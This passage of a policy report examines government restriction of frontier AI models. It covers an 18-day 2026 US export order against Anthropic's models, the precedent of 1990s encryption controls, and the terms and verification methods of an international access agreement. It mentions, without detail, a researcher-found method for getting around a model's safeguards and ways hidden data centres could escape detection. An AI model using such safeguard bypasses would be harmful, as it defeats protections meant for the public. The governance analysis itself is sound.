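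Several imperfect measures can provide good protection together. If, for illustration, each of nine independent measures stopped only 30% of attackers, about 4% (0.7^9) would get past all of them. Real measures are less independent, because a state programme with its own laboratory and DNA machines could avoid several at once, while a novice might fail at almost any of them.

Restricting a model is only one such layer, and the others keep working after an open-weight model catches up. This makes a short lag less alarming in biology than it would otherwise be, provided governments build the other layers in time. Developers could also loosen some limits on scientists as those layers improve, because an answer does less harm if the person who gets it can't obtain the materials. This protection can have gaps, though, because a buyer whom an American company turns away can try a seller in a country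 without screening rules.

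## What happens when one government restricts access alone

Most of the companies that build the strongest closed models are American, so the United States can restrict those models without asking any other government. In June 2026 it did so for 18 days using export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad.

### When using a model counts as an export

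The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls on dual-use items. Customs officers can look for a machine tool at the border, but know-how can leave the country in somebody's head. American rules therefore treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If the virologist's laboratory in Boston shows controlled plans to a visiting Brazilian researcher, it has exported them to Brazil, even if the visitor stays in Boston for years. Permanent residents and refugees generally don't count as foreign persons.

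Someone who uses a hosted model gets its answers but not its weights or code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, according to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless treated giving a foreigner access to a hosted model as an export.

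The deemed-export rule makes sense for visitors who could go home and build the controlled item. A researcher who asks Fable how a protein folds learns about the protein, but nothing that would help her build Fable, unless her questions are part of a distillation campaign.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatening criminal and civil penalties, as reported in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the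 company's employees.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. It couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it closed both models to everyone and left its older models running. Even a passport check at login would not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many companies build a model into their own tools, which may pass on requests from foreign staff without anyone logging in to Claude.

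Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, said the department had never used this power. The second lets BIS tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The stated reason for the order was the fear that such services would use the models. Lutnick gave no details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a method, found by researchers at Amazon, for getting around some of Fable's safeguards. Mayer Brown says using these grounds against foreigners from every country is unprecedented.

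Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence he had, whether he had followed the required procedure, and whether other models still available to the public had the same ability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that orders issued by this kind of letter didn't require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

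On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions. Fable stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. According to Spencer Fane, he set no criteria for restoring them and offered no hearing or appeal.

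In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to report serious failures to them quickly. It also promises to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to help write a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continues work it had done with the government for nearly two years.

Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 so that the government could test the model's security, according to Quartz (2026). The limited launch began on 26 June with 20 partners, and chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI agreed to the request but said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under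 restrictions* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

### What the pause achieved

The pause led Anthropic to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier burdens honest users by flagging harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

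The repair may have protected very few people. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the report. If so, a spy who lost access to Fable on 12 June could have got the same help from another model the same day. Anthropic was defending its own product, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests, but more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Officials could reply that they were worried about what else people might get out of Fable in the same way, which tests on a few known flaws can't settle. The government does not appear to have published an assessment showing that people could get anything more.

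Sorting users by nationality didn't help either, since an American criminal could have used the same technique.

The order is easier to defend as a warning to other companies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. More testing before release would be a gain, but a company that has watched what happened to Anthropic can't treat the system as voluntary, and it still doesn't know which test results would get its model closed.

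### Who lost access

Biologists probably lost little, because Fable had been public for only three days and its safeguards at launch blocked almost all biology questions. Scientists in other fields lost the best public model but could go back to Opus 4.8. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, wrote that British researchers had been studying the model and that hospitals had been piloting it. He may be right, but three days was too short for any hospital to come to depend on it.

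Security researchers lost more, because the models' main advantage was in their field. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). For several days after 26 June, more than 100 American institutions had access to Mythos 5 while partners in allied countries were still waiting. Those partners may have been able to use the older Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's other models remained available. Americans run software written in Japan and South Korea, so delaying repairs there leaves some American computers exposed to attack too.

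The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's newest models for two weeks. Some of those employees presumably worked on safeguards, so the order probably delayed the repair the government wanted.

Fable 5 had been available only briefly before the June order. A similar order against a model that laboratories had used for a year would do far more damage to science. Research agents would stop halfway through projects, and scientists would have to recheck their methods on a different model.

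### What other governments and users did

Foreign politicians concluded that they shouldn't depend on models that another government can turn off. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, as saying that Europe needs its own language models and open-weight models or will "face digital colonization". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the American government was meanwhile trying to persuade other countries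 to adopt American AI.

Governments did much less than they said, at least in the first weeks. France cited the case when it announced that it would replace the American company Palantir with a domestic supplier, but Palantir sells data analysis, and France was already moving away from American software. Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean developer Upstage, called for his country to become as self-reliant as it could, but South Korea had already launched a competition to develop Korean-language models. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cyber defence. Ten days later OpenAI limited its own new model at the US government's request, so turning to OpenAI would have left Japan dependent on the same government.

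Many programmers moved to Chinese models in June, but it is hard to say how many did so because of the order. OpenRouter, which lets users switch between more than 400 models, handled 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the last week of June. That was more than double the number a month earlier and 78% more than from American models, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. But Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February, and Zhipu released a strong new model, GLM-5.2, in the middle of June. Price also mattered. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, while Fable 5 cost $50. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it had cut its AI spending nearly in half, partly by switching to Chinese models.

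OpenRouter's users are mostly engineers, who can change models in minutes. Figures from Ramp, which tracks what its business customers spend on AI, show a much smaller shift. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms offering open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. In July Anthropic gained more business customers than any rival, raising its share from 42.4% to 43.5%. Any customers Anthropic lost because of the closure were too few to show up in its share a month later. Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models, which would fit both figures, since a company with a backup can keep its main supplier.

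### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had tried before to keep widely useful software from foreigners. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government classified strong encryption as a munition because it made foreign messages harder for intelligence agencies to read. For much of the 1990s, companies could easily export mass-market products only if the keys were about 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys Americans could use at home have about 300 trillion trillion times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

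Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook that contained encryption code, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code on it. Because printed code was treated differently, PGP's supporters could legally send books of the program's code abroad, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the software. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 of them from 35 countries.

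Some Americans challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. A panel of federal appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Peter Junger, a law professor, also sued, and in 2000 another appeals court held that the constitution's protection of speech extends to source code. It did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

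In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export mass-market encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Developers only had to notify the government to export published source code.

The controls left many people abroad using browsers with weak encryption for years. Most had just accepted the software they were given, while anyone with something serious to hide could get PGP. The controls therefore worked best on the people intelligence agencies had least reason to watch, and left their online shopping and banking easier to attack.

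| | Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What someone needs to build a rival product | Published mathematics and an ordinary computer | Large numbers of scarce chips and hundreds of millions of dollars |
| What a user has | A complete copy of the program | Only access, if the model is hosted; the weights, if it is open-weight |
| Whether the government can cut off existing users | No | Yes, if the model is hosted; no, if it is open-weight |
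| What foreigners can use instead | Products just as strong | Models that are usually some months behind |

Encryption is a poor comparison for a new hosted model. Unlike with PGP, volunteers could not have rebuilt Fable from a book, and Anthropic could shut it down in an evening. The comparison improves once a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally good model, because people can then copy that model as easily as they once copied PGP. Keeping the restriction after that repeats the 1990s mistake of restricting software that people abroad could already get.

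The legal comparison is weaker because programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but nobody can read a file of weights that way, and a customer who uses a hosted model isn't publishing anything. An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued over the June order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick has since withdrawn the order, so the court may never have to decide, and the next company to receive such a letter still wouldn't know whether it is lawful.

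### The 2025 rule on exporting weights

The government had already designed a control that suited AI better. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined new limits on chip exports with the first American controls on exporting model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption would have lifted the control on a closed model once a more powerful open-weight model was available, at about the point when restricting the closed model stopped being useful.

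A scientist in Kenya could still have used such a model through the developer's service, whereas the June order made that impossible. The harm to science would mostly have fallen on foreign institutions that needed the weights on their own computers.

The rule never took effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials objected to its complexity and to the way it sorted friendly countries into tiers. The rule would have kept companies from placing the weights in poorly protected data centres abroad, but it would not have stopped thieves or distillers, because they don't apply for licences. In June 2026 the government still had no published rule for this kind of technology, which helps to explain why it had to improvise with a letter.

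### What one leading country can still do

A leading country can cut off foreigners' access to its own companies' newest models within hours. The effect lasts until other models catch up. In computer security, open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to do so. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open ones less than a year, and concludes that a ban can only delay the problem. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in late June that Chinese systems had already caught up in two security evaluations. That is hard to reconcile with the tests by the British and American institutes, which found a clear gap on longer attacks. The June closure lasted 18 days, roughly a tenth of the usual lag, and for most of that time it also kept the models from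 defenders.

Limits on chip exports can make the delay longer, because a rival can't train a frontier model without chips. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, yet DeepSeek estimated this year that it was only three to six months behind. Its lag might have been shorter without the restrictions, and distillation may explain part of its progress. The effect will probably fade as Chinese companies make better chips, so export limits may delay a determined country by years but can't stop it permanently.

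A government with a large market also has some influence over foreign developers. Nolan reports that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 in return for a share of the revenue. The US government could require safety tests before an American cloud company offers such a model, and Moonshot would have a good reason to cooperate. But this requirement wouldn't stop an attacker who downloaded the weights and ran them without a cloud company's help.

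If a country restricts a model alone, it can avoid much of the harm done in June. It could publish in advance which abilities would lead to a restriction, approve laboratories and software companies in allied countries beforehand, and set an end date that only new evidence can extend. Anthropic could then have kept serving approved foreign users on 12 June, and those users would have had less reason to look for a model that nobody can switch off. But even a well-designed restriction can't bind developers in other countries. Washington can't order a developer in Hangzhou or Paris to withhold the weights of its next model, because only the Chinese and French governments could enforce such an order.

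## What an international agreement would need to contain

Under an international agreement, the American and Chinese governments could each hold their own developers to the same rules. An agreement on access would be narrower than a general AI treaty and would apply only to models above a capability threshold. It would have to keep these models' dangerous abilities from attackers while leaving them available to scientists in every member state.

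### Six terms

Members would need common thresholds and tests, because each company now chooses its own and decides whether its models have crossed them. A company whose customers are impatient can judge its model more leniently than a rival would. Under common tests, run with the safeguards off, developers in Paris and Hangzhou would have the same duties if their models had the same abilities. The test questions would have to stay secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them wrongly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), adds that confirming a model's score is a separate problem from showing that the score measures a real danger. The laboratory trial with novices shows how much a score and the real danger can differ.

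An agreement would need to set a minimum security standard for model weights, because thieves will target whichever company guards a dangerous ability least well. Members could require Security Level 3, which should stop criminals and insiders, from the start, and Level 4 by a fixed date. Rival countries would benefit from each other's compliance. For example, a criminal could use a stolen Chinese model against an American hospital, so the United States has reason to want Chinese weights well guarded.

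The agreement would need a rule on open release, because one developer that always publishes its weights can end everyone else's restriction. Before publishing a model, developers would test it with its refusals removed, and withhold the weights if it crossed the threshold. Two exceptions would greatly reduce the harm to science. Developers could publish a model that is no more capable than an existing open-weight one, as the cancelled American rule of 2025 allowed, and they could publish versions trained without the most dangerous material. Under the first exception, a single release by a non-member could end the restriction for models at that level of capability, and members would have to accept this weakness.

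Members would also recognise scientists vetted in another member state, so that a virologist doesn't lose access because of her nationality. The danger is that attackers will look for the most careless authority. Suppose 30 countries take part and each has a 1% chance of approving a particular impostor. If he can apply to all of them, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will approve him is about 26% (1 − 0.99^30). If he can apply only in the country where his laboratory is, the chance stays at 1%.

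Sharing suspected misuse cases would make it harder for a suspended user to switch to another company, a move that the platform behind the chikungunya research was built to make. Reports should go to a small joint office as well as to the user's government, because that government may itself be running the suspicious programme.

The last term is guaranteed access for states that restrict themselves. Otherwise a country without a frontier developer would give up future open-weight models in return for a service that the US government can cut off within hours. Vetted institutions in such a country should get a restricted model at the same time and price as American institutions. Nuclear fuel offers a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails. The equivalent for AI might be a copy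 of the model in a well-guarded data centre in a third country. It would keep running if the developer's government cut off the service, but each extra copy is another target for thieves.

Members would need to decide how long the agreement lasts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) draws on the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their strategic nuclear weapons. That treaty ran for 15 years, could be extended by five, and allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Six months' notice might suit AI, since it is close to the usual lag in computer security. A 15-year term would need reviews, because the thresholds would be out of date within a year or two.

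### Lessons from three older arrangements

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections. In return, they can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes such as electricity and medicine. Inspectors measure nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. If a plant's records show 100 kg of plutonium and inspectors find 91 kg, enough for a bomb may be missing.

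The significant quantity also determines how often inspectors visit, because they must return before anyone could divert that much. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. A lower threshold is therefore safer only if someone pays for the extra inspections.

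Inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, inspectors check only selected facilities, under voluntary offers, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. This makes some sense when the aim is to stop more countries from getting the bomb. An AI agreement with the same arrangement would exempt the United States and China, where most frontier models are, so its inspections would have to start with the leading countries.

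The Australia Group coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after a UN investigation found that Western suppliers had provided materials for the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq war. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) reports that it has grown from 15 states to 42, plus the European Union. Members keep common lists of goods that need an export licence, including pathogens, laboratory equipment and 89 chemical weapons precursors. They take on no legally binding obligations and enforce the lists through their own laws. They also confidentially share which exports they have refused, and a "no undercut" policy discourages members from making sales that another member has refused.

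Brockmann reports that many countries outside the group have copied its lists. Governments can therefore align their rules and tell each other which requests they have refused without waiting for a treaty. An AI version would have to work faster, because the group meets once or twice a year and decides by consensus, while open-weight models can catch up within months. The group has occasionally changed its lists between meetings by adopting a proposal if no member objects before a deadline, and an AI agreement should do this routinely.

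The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. In 2013 its members added an entry on "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Britain and France had pressed for the entry after repressive governments used Western spyware against dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) explains that the entry covered the tools for operating such software and the technology for developing it, including the sample attacks researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

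A researcher who found a flaw could therefore need a licence to explain it to a foreign software company. In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan, and Threatpost reported that HP blamed Japan's version of the rules. HP had reportedly spent more than $1 million studying the rules (SC Media, *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*). The US Commerce Department proposed its own rule but withdrew it after an outcry. Katie Moussouris, a technical expert in the later talks, wrote that paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks (The Hill, *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*).

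In December 2017 the members exempted software for authorised updates and technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. They also narrowed the entry to tools specially designed to command and control intrusion software. A later American rule kept the exemptions for disclosure and response, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. The members took four years to repair a text that security researchers could have corrected before they adopted it. An AI agreement should have its research exemptions in the first version, and the scientists who will depend on them should help write them.

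### What inspectors could check

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so inspectors can't look for a shortfall as they do with plutonium. They also can't tell what a model can do by measuring the file. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a contrasting example from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. AI researchers have no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

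Inspectors can instead check the inputs a developer needs to build a model and how the model behaves once built. The table's readiness ratings for technical methods come mainly from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rated 20 of them in April 2026. Baker and colleagues assess the methods that rely on staff.

| What inspectors check | What it detects | What it misses | Readiness in 2026 |
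|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | New chips that disappear on the way to a data centre | Chips sold before the register began | Needs engineering, but no new research |
| Location of chips | Chips that have moved to another country | What the chips are computing | Needs engineering, but no new research |
| Satellite images and power use | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing | Usable now |
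| Cloud companies' records | Large training runs by customers | Developers with their own chips, and customers who split up their work | Usable now if the companies cooperate |
| Visits to data centres | False statements about known sites | Undeclared sites, and changes between visits | Usable now |
| Counters built into chips | How much calculation a chip has done | Older chips without counters | Needs research |
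| Rerunning parts of a training run | A run that differs from the developer's description | Runs that nobody declared | Needs research |
| Developers' tests, vetting and security | Missing tests and careless approvals | Good behaviour put on for the visit | Ordinary audits now; the strictest not yet feasible |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know about | Secrets within a small, loyal group | Usable now |

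A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using such checks first to enforce American export controls, which would test them before an AI agreement depended on them.

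Inspectors can audit a training run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, together with a record of the data it used. Inspectors choose a short stretch of the run, repeat the calculation and check whether they get the same result. They would need a computer that both sides trust, and the developer would have to be sure that the inspectors couldn't take its weights.

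The methods that would help a treaty most are the least mature. Counters in chips might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common, according to an estimate Ansari cites. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari argues that such devices don't need to be tamper-proof if inspectors can see the tampering, as they can with a broken seal in a nuclear plant, and this standard is much easier to meet.

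Hidden data centres are the hardest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably find a site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it has large cooling equipment on an unusually small building. A site with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undiscovered, deliberately concealed sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

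An agreement on access would depend less on finding hidden training sites than a ban on training would. Nobody can secretly release a model for anyone to download, so members would learn of most breaches of the open-release rule within hours. Inspectors could test vetting by submitting fictitious applications, and test security by hiring people to break in. It would be harder to check whether members share all their misuse cases, because withholding a report leaves no trace. Members would still need to look for large hidden sites, since a state could secretly train a model above the threshold and never submit it for testing.

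### Treaty drafts and what they leave open to science

The best-developed treaty drafts aim to stop more capable AI from being built, rather than to share access to it. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention to propose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, produced a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues fear that AI far beyond human ability would cause human extinction.

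One proposed agreement would ban any training run of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek's R1 model used about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover training new models like those already in use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

A lower limit requires inspectors to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found other proposals with bans starting at 10^25 and 10^27 calculations. The next table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second per chip, which is plausible for an H100.

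| Limit on training | 1,000 chips reach it in | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 calculations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 calculations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 calculations | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which helps to explain the rule about 16 chips. The higher limit is far easier to check now, but it will become harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount of calculation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^27 calculations today would need about 4 × 10^25 after three years, and 10,000 chips could reach it in 107 days instead of eight years.

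MIRI's draft is severe, but it would restrict most scientists less than one might expect. A biologist could keep using today's models and train small ones without permission, and the draft explicitly exempts safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. AI researchers would lose a great deal, because the draft also bans research that would make general models more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, including automated reviews of code and sting operations. Academics whose work is close to the banned topics would work under suspicion, and some would probably leave the field.

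The draft doesn't settle who may use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone could already use a model to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and that this would be more invasive. Since OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical in computer security, governments that adopted MIRI's draft today would probably still need rules on vetting and access.

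Baker and colleagues describe ways to check compliance with an agreement and leave the rules to governments, but one of their examples is close to what an access agreement needs. Developers would test how much a new model helps people get weapons of mass destruction, and would have to address any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Inspectors would look only at projects that use thousands of chips for months, so almost all university research would continue without oversight.

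One proposal includes six largely independent ways of catching a violation: security features in chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each had a 50% chance of exposing any given secret project, a figure chosen only for illustration, all six together would expose about 98% of such projects. The first three aren't ready, and the other three would expose about 88%. Even 88% is optimistic, because a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblowing and interviews at the same time.

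*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses more confidence that, with enough political will, governments could verify compliance with many kinds of agreement even if they had to start very soon. It lists securing model weights against theft as part of the work that must begin early. Securing them would be worthwhile even if no agreement followed.

Finding a violation helps only if there is time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause the development of frontier models while chips continue to improve and accumulate. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later, it would need less than six months because it would have much more computing power. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, because deterring a secret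 project then requires more monitoring than the countries will pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start.

Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and they depend on assumptions about how governments value safety and advantage. They still suggest that an agreement should include a review at least once a year. In Gan's model, scientists could continue safety research and use existing models during the pause, but they would have to wait for better ones.

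### A biologist applies from Nairobi

Suppose Kenya has joined an access agreement with the six terms. A virologist in Nairobi is studying samples from an outbreak and wants to ask a restricted American model which mutations might weaken the protection from existing antibodies. Kenya has no frontier developer, so she needs a foreign company to give her access.

She applies to the Kenyan authority responsible for vetting. Its staff confirm who she is, visit the laboratory and read her plans. They then issue a certificate that names her team, the topic and an expiry date. Her application could fail because nobody in the office understands virology, in which case a regional body could vet applicants for several countries. An official could also turn her down because she has criticised the government, so she would need a right of appeal to someone outside Kenya.

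The certificate goes to the American developer, which must accept it within, say, ten working days unless it has specific evidence against her. The company may still look for a reason to refuse, since people will blame it if she misuses the model. The agreement should therefore make the country that issued the certificate responsible for vetting mistakes.

The American government could still cut off certificate holders with another order like that of June 2026, so the agreement's members would have to exempt them from export licences. Every government will insist on an exception for emergencies, but if that exception is broad, the agreement would guarantee very little. A reasonable compromise would let a government suspend access for two weeks, after which it would have to show the other members its evidence or restore access.

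She then has to pay for the analysis, which would cost $2,000 at Mythos 5.2's output price if it produced 50 million tokens. That could be a serious expense for a small laboratory. The law may also require her patients' records to stay in Kenya. A fund could cover the cost, and she could remove the patients' details before sending anything, but somebody has to arrange both before the outbreak starts.

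Three weeks later the virus changes, and she starts asking how it evades immunity. The developer's software flags the sudden change in questions from a foreign account. The reviewer in California may not have heard of the outbreak, but the Kenyan authority certainly has, so the reviewer should ask it before suspending her or alerting other developers. If her certificate covers only the original virus, she may also need a new one when she has the least time to apply.

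Her access depends on six things: the vetting, the developer's acceptance, the American government's consent, the money and data arrangements, a fair review of the alert, and a quick change to her certificate. If each went well 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of honest applicants would get access. At 98% for each, about 89% would. Members could find the weak points by publishing, for each applicant's country, how many certificates each developer accepted, how long acceptance took, and how often governments intervened.

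## Getting states to agree

An access agreement would help a virologist in Nairobi only if the United States and China both signed it and kept to it. Each government wants to keep dangerous AI capabilities from attackers, but each also gains if its own developers face fewer restrictions than the other's. Whether both can hold back from releasing a powerful system depends on how much harm the release would do and how much a state would gain from it.

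### When restraint holds

Suppose two states each have a developer whose model has just gained a dangerous ability. Each state can restrict the model or let the developer release its weights. Releasing wins users, so a state that releases alone gains 3 points, and each gains 1 point if both release. A state that restricts alone loses 1 point because users leave. Once either state releases, attackers everywhere can use the model, so both states suffer the harm. If both restrict, neither gains nor loses points. These points are invented, and the table gives the result for one of the two states.

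| Harm to each state from a release | This state's choice | If the other restricts | If the other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Restrict | 0 | −11 |
| 10 | Release | −7 | −9 |
| 2 | Restrict | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | Release | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | Restrict | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | Release | 3 | 1 |

When the harm is 10, a state does best by restricting if the other state restricts. If the other releases, the damage happens anyway, so the state may as well release too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Here a state should restrict if it thinks the chance of the other restricting is more than about 22%. If the harm were 4, that threshold would be about 67%.

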